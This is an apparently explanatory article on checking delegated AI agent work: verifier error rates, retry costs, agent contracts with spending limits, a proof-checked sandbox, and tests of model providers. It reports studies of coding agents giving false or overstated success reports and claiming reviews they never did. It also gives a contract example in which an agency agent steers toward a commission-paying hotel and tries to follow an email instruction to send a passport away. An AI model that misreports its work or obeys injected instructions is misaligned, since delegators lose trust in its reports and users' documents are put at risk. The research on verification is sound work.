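# Checking delegated AI work before accepting it: quality targets, cost limits and automated grading

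## What it means to check delegated work before accepting it

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that carries out a task over many steps, for instance by editing files, running commands or searching the web, and returns a result. People give agents long software tasks, research questions and office work, and agents pass parts of their tasks to other agents. Whoever delegates a task has to decide what to do with the result, usually without having watched the work. Redoing the work to check it would defeat the purpose of delegating.

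The delegator is the person or AI system that hands out a task and decides whether to accept the result. The worker is the AI agent that does the task, also called a subagent if another agent directs it. The verifier checks the result and may be a program, a language model, a person or a proof checker (software that confirms every step of a formal proof). *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) treats the check as the event that turns a provisional output into a settled one. Payment, the worker's reputation and liability for later damage all depend on it.

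### One task, from request to acceptance

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a small real case. A developer's server kept reporting missing database tables, and the developer asked a coding agent to repair the step that sets up the database. The specification, or written statement of what the result must satisfy, could have been one line: "After a restart, the server finds its tables." The agent added code to create the tables and reported that they would now exist before anything tried to read them. The developer restarted the server, got the same errors and objected. The agent then reread its routine and found that the code discarded every database command because each block of commands began with a comment.

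Restarting the server was the verifier in this case, and it took almost no effort. It led the developer to ask for a revision, whereas a good result would have led to acceptance and a hopeless one to rejection. If the developer had relied on the agent's message instead, they would have accepted a bad result, which is called a false acceptance. The opposite mistake, a false rejection, is when a good result fails the check. This would have happened if the agent's code had been right but the developer had restarted an old copy of the server.

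It helps to choose the check before the work begins. Tomašev and colleagues call this "contract-first decomposition", in which a delegator that cannot reliably verify a subtask should keep splitting it until each piece matches a check it does have, such as an automated test. *DelegateEval* (2026), an evaluation of platforms for personal service agents, builds on the same principle. *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark in which one agent directs others, likewise instructs the directing agent to state the expected deliverables and acceptance criteria for each subagent, and to reuse an output only if it satisfies the agreed return contract. Some errors still come to light long after the work has been accepted.

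### Three questions about the same piece of work

In the database case, the result was bad and the worker's report on it was false. Either can happen without the other, and neither shows whether the worker stayed within its limits on money, time and permissions. A delegator therefore has to check whether the result is good, whether the worker stayed within those limits, and whether its report is true.

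Limits need their own check because a run can break them and still produce a correct result. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, give the example of "handle my travel", an instruction that sets no spending ceiling and leaves open whether the agent may buy a non-refundable ticket. They want evaluations to count technically completed, policy-compliant and externally verified outcomes separately. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) similarly grades every run twice. The task's ordinary evaluator determines success from the end state, and a second grader records other failures, including some in runs that the evaluator passed.

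Delegators are more tempted to trust the worker's report than any other part of delegated work. Yang and colleagues sampled 435 work reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. This figure doesn't measure how often the work itself was faulty, because an agent can misdescribe a good repair or accurately describe an unfinished one. In a separate set of cases, where users had challenged a claim and the agent had conceded, overstated success was by far the most common fault. Resolving such a problem took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time, which excludes the time the user spent between an agent's output and the next message.

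Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested the same weakness under controlled conditions in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They asked agents running on twelve models to review collections of files, then checked the logs to see whether at least one line of each file had reached the agent. In 67.9% of runs, the agent received no text from at least one file. In 80.4% of those runs, it either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. The researchers designed the scenarios to require thorough reading, so these rates should not be applied to agent work in general.

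Smyth and colleagues had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, against 32.4% for agents that had touched every file. Agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed the most, 76.8%. An honest report is therefore no sign of good work, though the delegator can learn from it that there is more to look for. Smyth and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that agents make false claims because training rewards the appearance of completion. When a task is long and tedious, claiming to have done it takes much less effort than doing it.

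Evidence for all three questions therefore has to come from outside the worker's own account, such as from logs, files, receipts or a fresh run of the program, but it is not always available. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* that A2A, a protocol through which agents hand tasks to one another, lets a worker keep its plans and tools hidden. This suits companies that want to protect their methods, but it makes the work harder to verify.

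### Targets for a service and the single result

Companies that buy computing services have long relied on measurable targets, and contracts for agents are starting to use the same terms. Google's *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter on running large online services, distinguishes three terms that people often confuse. A service-level indicator is a measured quantity, such as response time. A service-level objective is a target for that quantity. A service-level agreement is a contract that includes the target and the consequences if the provider misses it.

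AWS's *Amazon Compute Service Level Agreement* is an ordinary example. AWS promises to make reasonable efforts to keep the service available 99.99% of each month for customers who spread their rented servers over at least two separate sites. That allows a little over four minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. If availability falls below 99.99%, the customer can claim a credit of 10% of the monthly bill for the affected region. The credit rises to 30% if availability is below 99%, and to 100% if it is below 95%. The customer has to file the claim in time, with logs that document the outage. The credit applies only to future payments and is generally the only remedy.

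AWS measures here whether the servers can be reached from outside, so a server that was reachable all month but produced wrong results would count as fully available. Google's chapter lists correctness as important for every system, but adds that it is usually not the responsibility of the engineers who keep the service running. Correctness is most of what someone delegating work wants, so an objective for an agent might require 95% of results to be correct and delivered within ten minutes.

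If a provider exactly meets that objective over 1,000 jobs, 50 results are still wrong, and the contract does not identify them. The average may also cover very different kinds of job. If the agent got 99% of 800 routine jobs right and 79% of 200 hard ones, it got 792 plus 158, or 950, right in total. The provider has met the 95% objective, but a delegator holding the answer to a hard job faces a 21% chance that it is wrong. Google's chapter describes the same effect in response times, using a service where a typical request takes 50 milliseconds but one in twenty takes 20 times as long. A target over many jobs is useful for choosing a provider and for claiming money back, but deciding whether to accept a particular result requires checking that result.

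### What share of accepted results is good

Checks make mistakes, so passing one is evidence of quality and seldom proof. How strong the evidence is depends on three numbers. Let p be the share of the worker's results that are good, a the chance that a good result passes, and b the chance that a bad result passes. Out of all results, a fraction pa are good and pass, and a fraction (1 − p)b are bad and pass. The share of accepted results that are good is therefore

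pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

A verifier with a = 0.9 and b = 0.3 passes 90% of good results and 30% of bad ones. If 60% of a worker's results are good, then out of 1,000 results, 540 of the 600 good ones and 120 of the 400 bad ones pass. The delegator accepts 660 results, and about 82% of them are good. On harder tasks, where only 20% of results are good, the same verifier checks 800 bad results instead of 400. It passes 240 of them along with 180 good ones, so the good share of accepted results falls to about 43%, even though the verifier's error rates haven't changed.

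Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, derives the same formula and restates it in terms of odds, the ratio of good results to bad ones. Acceptance multiplies the odds by a/b, which is 3 in this example, so odds of 1.5 become 4.5 and odds of 0.25 become 0.75. If a equals b, the multiplier is 1 and the check changes nothing, however strict it looks. When good results are rare, many of the results that even an accurate checker accepts can be wrong. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) gives an example in which 1% of proposed findings are correct and the checker passes 90% of correct findings and 1% of incorrect ones. About 48% of the accepted findings are correct.

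The values 0.9 and 0.3 are plausible. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, cites a language model that checked answers to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and passed 33.6% of wrong answers while failing 16.2% of right ones. At those rates, about 79% of accepted results would be good if p = 0.6, and about 38% if p = 0.2.

Both a and b depend on whose work the verifier is checking. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared 37 models on nine sets of problems and measured how much more often accepted answers were right than the solver's answers overall. The gain was smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when the checker came from a different model family. Errors can also be concentrated in particular tasks, which an average hides. *VerifierBench* (2026) examined checking programs written by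 language models and traced 87.9% to 96.0% of false rejections to programs that rejected every result for their task, good or bad. A worker whose results are checked by such a program cannot pass by trying again.

### What an accepted result costs

The price of one attempt is a poor guide to the price of a usable result. Cost per accepted result is all spending on attempts, checking and repair, divided by the number of results accepted. *AIChipBench* (2026), which tests agents on chip design, counts only spending on attempts, including failed ones, and treats the figure as undefined rather than zero if the delegator accepts nothing. Leaving out failed attempts can make a worker look much cheaper than it is. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), a comparison of agent set-ups on one software task, the median failed run used 181,806 input tokens (the units of text for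 which model providers charge), compared with 81,510 for the median completed run.

Retrying raises the number of accepted results and usually the cost of each one. *The Retry Tax* (Huang, 2026) used recorded runs of one coding agent on 500 software tasks to estimate the effect of letting it start over after each failure. With one attempt, the agent completed 59.7% of tasks at about $0.70 per completed task. With up to four attempts, it completed 70.0% at $1.32 each, and the completions added by the fourth attempt cost about $10.14 each. The agent completes easy tasks early, so later attempts go mostly to tasks it tends to fail. These figures exclude the cost of checking, which includes the hours of any expert who has to read the result. If the grader is imperfect, each retry also gives a bad result another chance to pass.

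Cost per accepted result falls when a verifier accepts more bad work, so a low figure can be misleading. Suppose each attempt costs $1 and each check $0.20, so that 1,000 results cost $1,200. With the verifier from the earlier example and p = 0.2, the delegator pays $2.86 per accepted result but $6.67 per accepted result that is actually good. A verifier that passed everything would lower the cost per accepted result to $1.20 without rejecting any bad work. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) treats a cost per solved task as only as reliable as the verification behind it. Its procedure keeps a log of what the model proposed, a record of what the simulation tool executed, and an independent recomputation of the result.

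### Tasks with a known answer, with partial checks, and with neither

How low a delegator can push b depends largely on the task. Some tasks have a ground truth, a known correct answer to compare the result against, such as the total of a set of invoices that someone has already added up. The comparison takes little effort and is nearly free of error. Such tasks are mostly useful for testing workers, since a delegator who already has the answer seldom needs someone else to find it.

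For many other tasks, the delegator has only partial checks. Tests can show that a program behaves correctly on the cases they cover, and a database query can show that a record changed. A proof checker is the strongest of these, but it establishes only the formal statement, and someone still has to judge whether that is what the delegator wanted. Zhu and Cai find automatic checks strongest where the outcome leaves a structured trace of this kind. For aims such as making a document accurate, they recommend checking in layers, first with whatever tests a machine can run, then with independent models or tools, and finally with a person who is responsible for the remaining judgement.

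Other tasks have neither a known answer nor a check that tests what matters. For example, the delegator of a memo on whether to enter a new market can confirm that it has the requested sections and a clear recommendation, but may not know for years whether the recommendation is right. A common substitute is a rubric, a list of grading criteria, often applied by a model judge, a language model that grades another model's output. If the criteria reward structure, confidence and apparent completeness, a worthless memo can meet them as readily as a good one, because a language model can produce those qualities easily. In the formula, b rises towards a, until acceptance no longer helps the delegator distinguish good work from bad.

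Smyth and colleagues suggest that an evaluator may even rate a report that discloses its gaps below one that claims to be complete. Suppose that, for this reason, only 70% of good memos pass, compared with 90% of bad ones. With p = 0.2, about 16% of accepted memos would be good, compared with 20% if the delegator had picked at random. The delegator would not easily notice, because estimating a and b requires sorting a sample of memos into good and bad by some better method, and the task is in this group because it lacks such a method.

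## Contracts that set quality and spending limits for an agent

A delegator can set terms before the work starts, such as what the worker must return, how much it may spend and what will end the job. If the delegator writes these terms in a form that software can read, a program can stop a worker that overspends. Contracts between programs go back to the Contract Net Protocol of 1980, in which programs bid to decide which of them does a task. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) uses a contract to set what the chosen worker may consume and for how long.

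### The seven parts of an agent contract

Ye and Tan write a contract as C = (I, O, S, R, T, Φ, Ψ). The table explains each part, with examples based on theirs.

| Part | What it fixes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I, input | What the worker receives | A code repository and the number of a proposed change |
| O, output | The form of the deliverable and its minimum quality | A summary, a list of issues and a verdict; the worker must correctly identify 80% of the issues |
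| S, skills | The tools the worker may use | An agent hired for data analysis may not call payment services |
| R, resources | Upper limits on consumption | 100,000 tokens, 50 calls to outside services, 10 rounds, $5 |
| T, time | A start and a maximum duration | A 5 p.m. deadline, restated as a duration from the start |
| Φ, success criteria | Weighted conditions for success | The worker has processed every item; accuracy exceeds 95% |
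| Ψ, termination | Events that end the contract whether or not the work succeeded | An exhausted budget, a cancellation, an unrecoverable error |

The success criteria work by adding up weights. Each condition φᵢ has a weight wᵢ, and the worker fulfils the contract if

Σ wᵢ · 1[φᵢ] ≥ θ,

where 1[φᵢ] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't, and θ is a threshold that the delegator chooses. Suppose the weights are 0.5 for processing every item, 0.3 for accuracy above 95% and 0.2 for a review by a second agent, with θ = 0.7. A worker that processes every item and gets its review scores 0.7 and fulfils the contract, even if its accuracy is 60%. When the weights add up to 1, a condition is indispensable only if its weight exceeds 1 − θ, so accuracy would need a weight above 0.3 here. A delegator who picks weights by feel can easily make an essential condition optional.

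The formula also assumes that each condition can be checked. Checking "accuracy above 95%" requires a ground truth or a verifier, and if the verifier wrongly accepts the work, the contract counts as fulfilled.

A contract starts as a draft and becomes active once the resources are available. It ends in exactly one of four states. It is fulfilled if the work passes the success test, violated if the worker reaches a resource limit first, expired if time runs out, and terminated if someone cancels it. There is no state for rejected work. A worker that stops early with a poor result has neither passed the test nor reached a limit, so under these rules the contract stays active until the worker uses up its budget on further attempts, time runs out or the delegator cancels. If an audit log recorded only the end state, a reader could not tell whether the work was poor or just slow.

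### Dividing a budget among workers

Agents that delegate to other agents need a rule for sharing the budget. Under Ye and Tan's rule, which they call a conservation law, the workers' combined use of each resource must not exceed the budget in the directing agent's contract. Workers can in turn write contracts for workers of their own, but no agent can hand out more than it received.

The directing agent can divide the budget equally, in proportion to the expected difficulty of each subtask, or according to what the workers request. Ye and Tan suggest reserving 10–15% for coordination and surprises. With a budget of 100,000 tokens, a 10% reserve and an equal split, three workers would get 30,000 each. If the first finishes after using 18,000, its unused 12,000 go into the reserve, which then holds 22,000 for workers that need more.

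The directing agent can enforce the rule on allocations by adding them up before the work starts. Enforcing it on consumption is harder, because every worker has to stay within its share.

### Why a token limit stops a worker late

A model provider reports a call's token use when the call finishes. Some providers now send running counts while the model writes, but Ye and Tan note that delegators still cannot reserve tokens in advance with a guaranteed limit, or cancel a call halfway and keep the partial output. A monitor can add up token use after each call and block the next one, but a single large call can still exceed the limit.

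This happened in one of Ye and Tan's trials, in which a worker with a limit of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 when the monitor halted it. They still report zero conservation violations across all 50 trials, because they count a violation only if the allocated budgets add up to more than the parent's. The parent's budget was 100,000 tokens, so even a 15% reserve wouldn't absorb the 16,000-token overrun if the other workers used their full shares. The allocation rule held in every trial, but following it doesn't guarantee that total spending stays within the parent's budget.

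Ye and Tan enforce limits through both prompts and a monitor outside the worker. The prompts state how much budget remains, which helps the worker economise, but models often exceed a tight limit that exists only in the prompt. The monitor halts the worker regardless of what the model does. It can enforce a limit on rounds or outside calls exactly, since it can count them before allowing another. It also checks elapsed time before each action, though a slow action already under way can still run past the deadline.

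The delegator can limit the overrun by calculating the most a call could cost before sending it. The sample code in Anhaia's *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself* charges each call to a $1 budget after the call returns. It charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, and allows at most 1,024 output tokens per call. A call with 100,000 input tokens would cost up to about $0.32, so a conversation that had already cost $0.99 could end at $1.31. If the program added that worst case to the running total before sending the request, it could refuse the call and stay under $1. However, it would also refuse some calls that would have stayed within the budget.

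### The $47,000 loop

Anhaia's title refers to a story that Ye and Tan also use to introduce their framework. For eleven days, two agents in a four-agent research system kept asking each other for clarification, and the team noticed when it received a $47,000 bill.

The story comes from one first-hand account. Anhaia traces it to a post on Medium, a blogging site, which the news site Tech Startups covered in November 2025. The engineer who told it was Teja Kusireddy, according to okodi's *The AI Agent That Cost $47,000 While Everyone Thought It Was Working*. ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) attributes the system to GetOnStack, which was developing a platform with built-in spending limits, and warns that the account also promotes that product. None of these retellings cites an invoice, a usage log or any other record from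 outside the team.

The account's weekly costs of $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400 also add up to only $25,658, not $47,000. okodi says the remaining $21,342 went on infrastructure and computing that the account did not itemise, whereas Anhaia describes the whole $47,000 as spending on model calls. Some of the detail came later, including the exchange between an analysis agent and a verification agent. okodi reconstructs it from how such systems typically fail and marks the agents' names as illustrative, but Anhaia presents much the same exchange as fact.

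The mechanism is plausible whatever the exact sum. Each message in such a loop is a valid request that gets a valid reply, so monitoring for crashes and slow responses doesn't detect the problem. A limit on rounds or a timeout could have stopped the loop without a new kind of contract, and all eight agent frameworks that Ye and Tan compared already let developers set both. The frameworks lacked cost budgets, success criteria and rules for dividing a budget among workers.

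### Four experiments with contracted agents

Ye and Tan tested their contracts in four settings, using Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite, two small Google models from 2025. In the largest, one agent wrote code for 70 programming problems, and another ran it against test cases and either approved it or requested changes. The pair attempted every problem twice, once with a contract and once without.

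The pair used a mean of 34,606 tokens per problem without a contract and 3,461 with one, a 90% reduction. The success rate also fell, from 60.0% (42 problems solved) to 52.9% (37). Dividing mean tokens by the success rate gives about 57,700 tokens per success without a contract and about 6,500 with one, a nearly ninefold difference. Without a contract, the pair solved five more problems but used about 2.2 million more tokens in total, or some 436,000 for each additional solution.

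Ye and Tan point out that the drop in success was not statistically significant (p = 0.13), but that doesn't show that quality was equal. A calculation from the p-value shows that the results are compatible with anything from a gain of about 2 percentage points to a loss of about 16. The difference matters to a delegator who cares about solving the problem, but 70 problems are too few to determine it.

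The experiment also does not isolate the effect of the token limit. The contracted agents had at most three rounds, while the others had up to six. The contracted agents also received prompts about their budget and regular updates on how much they had used. Given the mean and variance that Ye and Tan report, none of the 70 contracted runs can have used more than about 30,000 tokens, so the 50,000-token limit cannot have stopped any of them. The reduction in token use must have come from the other differences, such as the cap on rounds and the prompts. Without a contract, the standard deviation was about 73,000 tokens, twice the mean, so a few very long runs account for much of the average. A lower cap on rounds alone might have achieved most of the reduction, but Ye and Tan did not test this.

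In the research experiment, three agents worked in sequence to gather material, analyse it and write a report on each of 50 topics. The contracts divided the 100,000 tokens among them and limited the first agent to six web searches. This is the experiment in which one worker reached 56,000 tokens. Model judges rated the reports, and the variance of their scores was 26.7 times lower with contracts. Most of that difference came from one run without contracts that failed badly. Excluding that run, the variance was only 1.4 times lower, and Ye and Tan estimated an 88.5% probability that contracts reduced it.

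A third experiment used 50 logic puzzles to compare contracts with different allowances for reasoning and time. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the known number exactly.

| Mode | Reasoning allowed | Time limit | Mean reasoning tokens | Timed out | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | None | 30 s | 0 | 26% | 70% |
| Economical | Low | 60 s | 718 | 14% | 76% |
| Balanced | Medium | 90 s | 1,519 | 10% | 86% |

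Ye and Tan interpret this as a trade of resources for quality, but timeouts may explain part of it. From the urgent mode to the balanced mode, the share of puzzles solved rose by 16 percentage points and the share that timed out fell by the same amount. If timeouts count as failures, the agent solved about 95% of the puzzles it finished in the urgent mode and about 96% in the balanced mode. Under the urgent contract, the agent seems to have failed mainly because it ran out of time, and a longer time limit might have let it solve many more puzzles without any extra reasoning.

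In the smallest experiment, agents wrote public messages for 24 emergencies. Contracts with a quality threshold of 0.80 and a cap on rounds reduced token use by 23%, and the difference in quality was again not significant (p = 0.32). One agent without a contract kept evaluating its own draft and never submitted anything, while the corresponding agent with a contract finished. This was the clearest example in the four experiments of a limit improving the result as well as the cost.

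### Checking an action before it runs

Stopping a worker after it exceeds a limit is often good enough for tokens but less so for payments, since a hotel may not return a deposit. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) moves the check to before the action. The worker runs in a sandbox, the Airlock, and can reach the outside world only through tools that the contract lists. With every tool call, it must supply a formal proof that the call keeps to the agreed terms. The Airlock runs the call only if a proof checker accepts the proof. If the checker rejects it, the worker gets an error message and can revise the proof or try something else.

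Their main example is a family's agent that hires a travel agency's agent to book a three-night trip and obtain a visa. Three terms must hold at every moment:

- Spending commitments total at most 2,000 euros, including fees.
- The passport goes only to the designated consulate.
- Every booked hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate the contract with a session in which the agency's agent is not entirely honest. The agent first tries to book Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating yet, so the call cannot have a valid proof and the Airlock refuses it. The agent requests a rating and gets a 5, then asks again and gets the same recorded 5. It then requests a rating for Hotel Aurora, gets an 8, and books a night for 900 euros. Later it reads an email with an instruction to send the passport to an unfamiliar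 address. It tries to send it, and the Airlock refuses that call too. The Airlock checks only whether a proposed action could break the terms, and does not look for commissions or fraudulent emails.

The statement to be proved comes from the Airlock, so the worker cannot substitute an easier one. Let C be the set of states in which the terms hold, and let D(i, s, s′) mean that a call with input i, starting in state s, could lead to state s′ according to a model of the tool. The worker must prove that

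for every s′, if D(i, s, s′) then s′ is in C,

and must do so for every compliant starting state s that fits the information it can see. It must also prove that the model allows at least one s′. Otherwise a call that the model didn't cover would pass automatically, because there would be no outcomes to check. After the 900-euro booking, the agent can prove that another booking for 1,000 euros is safe. It cannot prove this for 1,150 euros, since commitments would reach 2,050. The contract needs no separate limit on each payment, and the agent is free to choose the amounts and their order.

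This works because the amount in a booking call caps the charge, including fees, so the worst outcome is known in advance. A token budget could work the same way if each model call had a reliable maximum. The travel contract does not limit the tokens the agency's agent uses to reason and search for proofs. Finding a proof can take much more effort than checking it, and an agent that fails to find one cannot act even if the action is harmless. Circumstances may also change during the search, so the worker has to prove that its call would remain safe after a stated number of further steps by the Airlock, and start again if the search takes longer.

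Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the terms hold throughout the contract for every agent, including a malicious one, and provide a version of the argument in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The guarantee assumes that the Airlock isolates the worker, that the tool models cover everything the tools can do, and that a hotel that confirms a room keeps it. The family must also choose the right terms, since a contract could permit a flight and a hotel on different dates.

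The quality guarantee depends on how well a model rates the hotels. Both parties choose the model and its fixed prompt when they sign, and the proof establishes that the recorded rating is at least 7. If the model rates 30% of bad hotels at 7 or more, those hotels pass, and a hotel could write its description to win a high rating. Ciliberto and colleagues recommend testing the model on borderline and misleading examples before signing. They leave practical trials to later work, so there are no measurements yet of how often agents find proofs in time or what the proofs cost. The contract also holds the agency's fee of 300 euros until its agent proves that it has finished the job.

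### A language for service-level objectives

The contracts described so far govern individual jobs. A company that uses an agent for thousands of jobs may also want to agree with the provider on averages across them. *AgentSLA* (Jouneaux and Cabot, 2025) presents a language for writing such agreements in a form that software can process. The language uses JSON, a common text format for exchanging data, because protocols such as A2A already use it.

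An agreement in AgentSLA consists of guarantee terms. Each term names the agent it covers, any conditions that must hold before the term applies, and one or more service-level objectives. An objective compares a metric with a value, and an author can join several comparisons with "and" or "or". In Jouneaux and Cabot's example, the agent's average time to produce its first token over the last ten messages must be below one second.

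Two features address how agents vary from run to run and change over time. Every metric has fields for the uncertainty of its measurement, who supplies the measurement, and how much confidence that source deserves. A drift metric subtracts the average over the previous period from the average over the latest one. If an agent got 99% of one batch of jobs right and 96% of the next, the drift would be −3 percentage points. An objective could limit that decline even while the average was still above its target.

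The available metrics range from accuracy and response time to energy consumption and tests for racial or political bias. Jouneaux and Cabot based the list on ISO/IEC 25010, an international standard for software quality, and added qualities such as autonomy and sustainability. Some of the added qualities, including creativity, have no precise metric yet, and users cannot define their own metrics.

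The previous section's objective, that 95% of results be both correct and delivered within ten minutes, is harder to express. An author can require high accuracy and a low average response time, but these are separate conditions on separate averages. Even if 97% of results were correct and 97% arrived on time, the share that met both requirements could be as low as 94%. The language also only records the source of the accuracy figure, so something else would have to produce it.

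The agreements have no element for what happens if the provider misses a target. By Google's definition they are collections of service-level objectives, and the credits or refunds that would make them service-level agreements have to be specified elsewhere. Jouneaux and Cabot's software checks whether an agreement is well formed. It doesn't measure the agent or enforce anything, and an agent that received such an agreement through A2A would currently ignore it. Jouneaux and Cabot propose to generate monitors from the agreements, and eventually to replace an agent automatically if it misses its targets.

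### Whether a written contract makes code easier to review

A written contract might help the person reviewing the result even without automatic enforcement. *Software Delegation Contracts* (Schmalbach, 2026), a pilot study published in June, tested this with ten tasks on a web service of about 600 lines. The tasks included fixing bugs, adding missing tests, tidying code and correcting documentation. Agents running on two Claude models, Sonnet 4.6 and the weaker Haiku 4.5, did each task under two conditions. They received either a request of the kind a competent colleague might write or the same information as an explicit contract, which stated the objective, the files and commands they could use, the acceptance criteria and the evidence they had to return. This produced 30 matched pairs of runs, and four more runs added a fixed template for the report, for a total of 64.

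Schmalbach measured correctness with checks that the agents never saw. Bug fixes had to pass hidden tests. When the task was to write tests, a program inserted a defect into the code and checked whether the new tests caught it. All 64 runs passed, and no agent touched a file outside its task, so the contracts could not have improved either result.

Three instances of Sonnet 4.6 then graded every run without knowing its condition. The mean score for whether the report supplied enough evidence rose from 3.90 to 4.73 on a five-point scale. This score improved in 22 of the 30 pairs and worsened in none. The ambiguity score, where lower is better, fell from 1.30 to 1.07. The reports themselves changed much more than these scores did.

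| Reports that included | Ordinary request | Contract | Contract with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed files, with reasons | 7% | 93% | 100% |
| Commands the agent ran | 7% | 70% | 100% |
| Known limitations | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| Remaining risks | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| A checklist for the reviewer | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The agents almost never volunteered this information but usually supplied it if the contract required it, so a delegator who wants to know about remaining risks has to ask. The gain in evidence was larger for Haiku (1.00 points) than for Sonnet (0.75), and Schmalbach suggests that a contract partly makes up for a weaker model's poorer reporting habits.

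The contracts raised token use by 13%, from 20,087 to 22,690 per run, and running time by 38%, from 33 to 45 seconds. Scores for staying within the task also fell slightly, in four pairs, because some reviewers thought extra tests went beyond the request. Schmalbach advises delegators to state in the contract whether they want such extra work.

It is less clear that reviewing became faster, which is the kind of ease that matters most to a delegator. Schmalbach did not measure review time, and the mean report more than doubled in length, from 769 to 1,661 characters. The reviewers were models from the same family as the workers, and they may have recognised from a report's structure that it was written under a contract. An AI assistant, also from the Claude family, built the tasks, ran the agents, carried out the reviews and drafted the paper, following Schmalbach's study design. Human reviewers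 might value the additional sections less, or skip them.

The study also provides no evidence about how reviewers treat bad work, because every result was good. The average share of reviewers who accepted a result outright was 86% for ordinary requests and 93% for contracts, a difference that was not statistically significant. These figures estimate a, the chance that a good result passes, but not b, the chance that a bad one does. A thorough list of changes and limitations could help a reviewer find a defect, or could make defective code look trustworthy. In one incident that points towards the first possibility, an agent with an ordinary request wrote that its fix had repaired four failing tests when only two had been failing, and two of the three reviewers noticed. Schmalbach proposes a larger study with human reviewers and tasks hard enough for some of the agents to fail.

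## Checking that a model provider delivered and billed correctly

The spending limits in an agent's contract depend on token counts the model provider reports. A buyer often cannot check those counts because many providers hide the reasoning a model writes before its answer. The buyer usually cannot see which model ran either. A provider could save money by running a cheaper model than the one it advertised, or earn more by billing for tokens the model never produced.

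Substitution is easiest to investigate for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run them. In October 2026, *Kimi K3 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed 26 providers of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with output prices from $9 to at least $15 per million tokens. A buyer can send the same requests to several providers and compare the responses.

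### What the Kimi vendor verifier measures

Moonshot AI also sells access to its models directly, so buyers can compare other providers with the official service. The company's open-source test, *K2 Vendor Verifier*, sends each provider 4,000 requests and compares the responses with the official ones. It mainly checks tool calls, the formatted messages a model uses to make a program do something, such as run a search.

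The main measure is whether the provider's model calls a tool on the same requests as the official service. Let TP be the number of requests on which both call a tool, FP the number on which only the provider's model does, and FN the number on which only the official service does. Precision is TP / (TP + FP) and recall is TP / (TP + FN). The score, F1, is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

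The verifier also reports the share of the provider's tool calls that have the required format.

Language models generate text partly at random, so even the official service's outputs do not fully match from one run to the next. When Moonshot AI ran its own Kimi K2 Thinking several times, F1 averaged 76% and never fell below 75.81%, and the company accepts any provider above 73%. For Kimi K2 0905, the average was 84%, the minimum 82.71% and the threshold 80%. The table gives some of the results from 15 November 2025.

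| Model | Service | Requests with a tool call | F1 | Valid format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2 Thinking | Official | 1,958 | Baseline | 100% |
| K2 Thinking | Fireworks | 1,703 | At least 73% | 100% |
| K2 Thinking | Together | 1,893 | At least 73% | 84.63% |
| K2 Thinking | Chutes | 3,657 | 68.10% | 83.05% |
| K2 0905 | Official | 1,274 | Baseline | 100% |
| K2 0905 | Together | 1,266 | At least 80% | 71.96% |
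| K2 0905 | Groq | 1,042 | 69.52% | 100% |
| K2 0905 | Nebius | 644 | 50.60% | 84.47% |

Only two deployments of each model missed the F1 threshold. Chutes's F1 of 68.10% implies that it called a tool on about 1,912 of the 1,958 requests where the official service did, and on about 1,745 where the official service didn't. A service that called a tool on every request would have scored 65.7%, so a score near the threshold is less impressive than it looks. Nebius missed most of the official service's tool calls, matching only about 485 of 1,274.

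Groq's tool calls all had a valid format, but its model often called tools on different requests than the official service did. Software can force a model's output into the required format, and Moonshot AI advises providers to do this, so a perfect format score is weak evidence about which model ran. It also doesn't show that the calls were sensible, since a well-formed search for the wrong thing counts as valid.

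### Faults that look like substitution

A provider can run the right model and still fail the test. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to run Kimi K2 0905 on vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models. The vLLM setup produced 218 valid tool calls, while the official service produced 1,286. The software left out the marker that opens the model's reply, so the model often continued the conversation as plain text. It also garbled empty messages in the conversation history and discarded tool calls whose identifiers differed slightly from the official format.

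After Moonshot AI corrected the template that formats prompts, the number of valid calls rose to 1,007 and F1 rose to 83.57%, but 318 calls still failed validation. In some of these, the model called a tool that the request had not offered. The official service prevents this by restricting what the model can write.

Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* presents the current version, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, released with Kimi K2.6. Moonshot AI had traced many complaints to wrong sampling settings, which control how randomly a model picks its words, so the verifier first checks that the provider enforces the right ones. It then tests the model on text in images, other visual questions, long mathematical answers, tool calls and agentic coding. The long answers can reveal damage from quantization, storing a model's parameters with fewer bits to save memory. A full run took about 15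 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Buyers cannot repeat the coding test because Moonshot AI has not released it.

Moonshot later released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and K3.1 Pro in October, as Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. The company plans to shut down its own K2 services at the end of December, according to TrustList's *Moonshot to retire its Kimi K2 API models*. Buyers will then have to compare K2 providers' responses with stored official ones. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, an outside adaptation of the test, already does this.

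### An independent comparison

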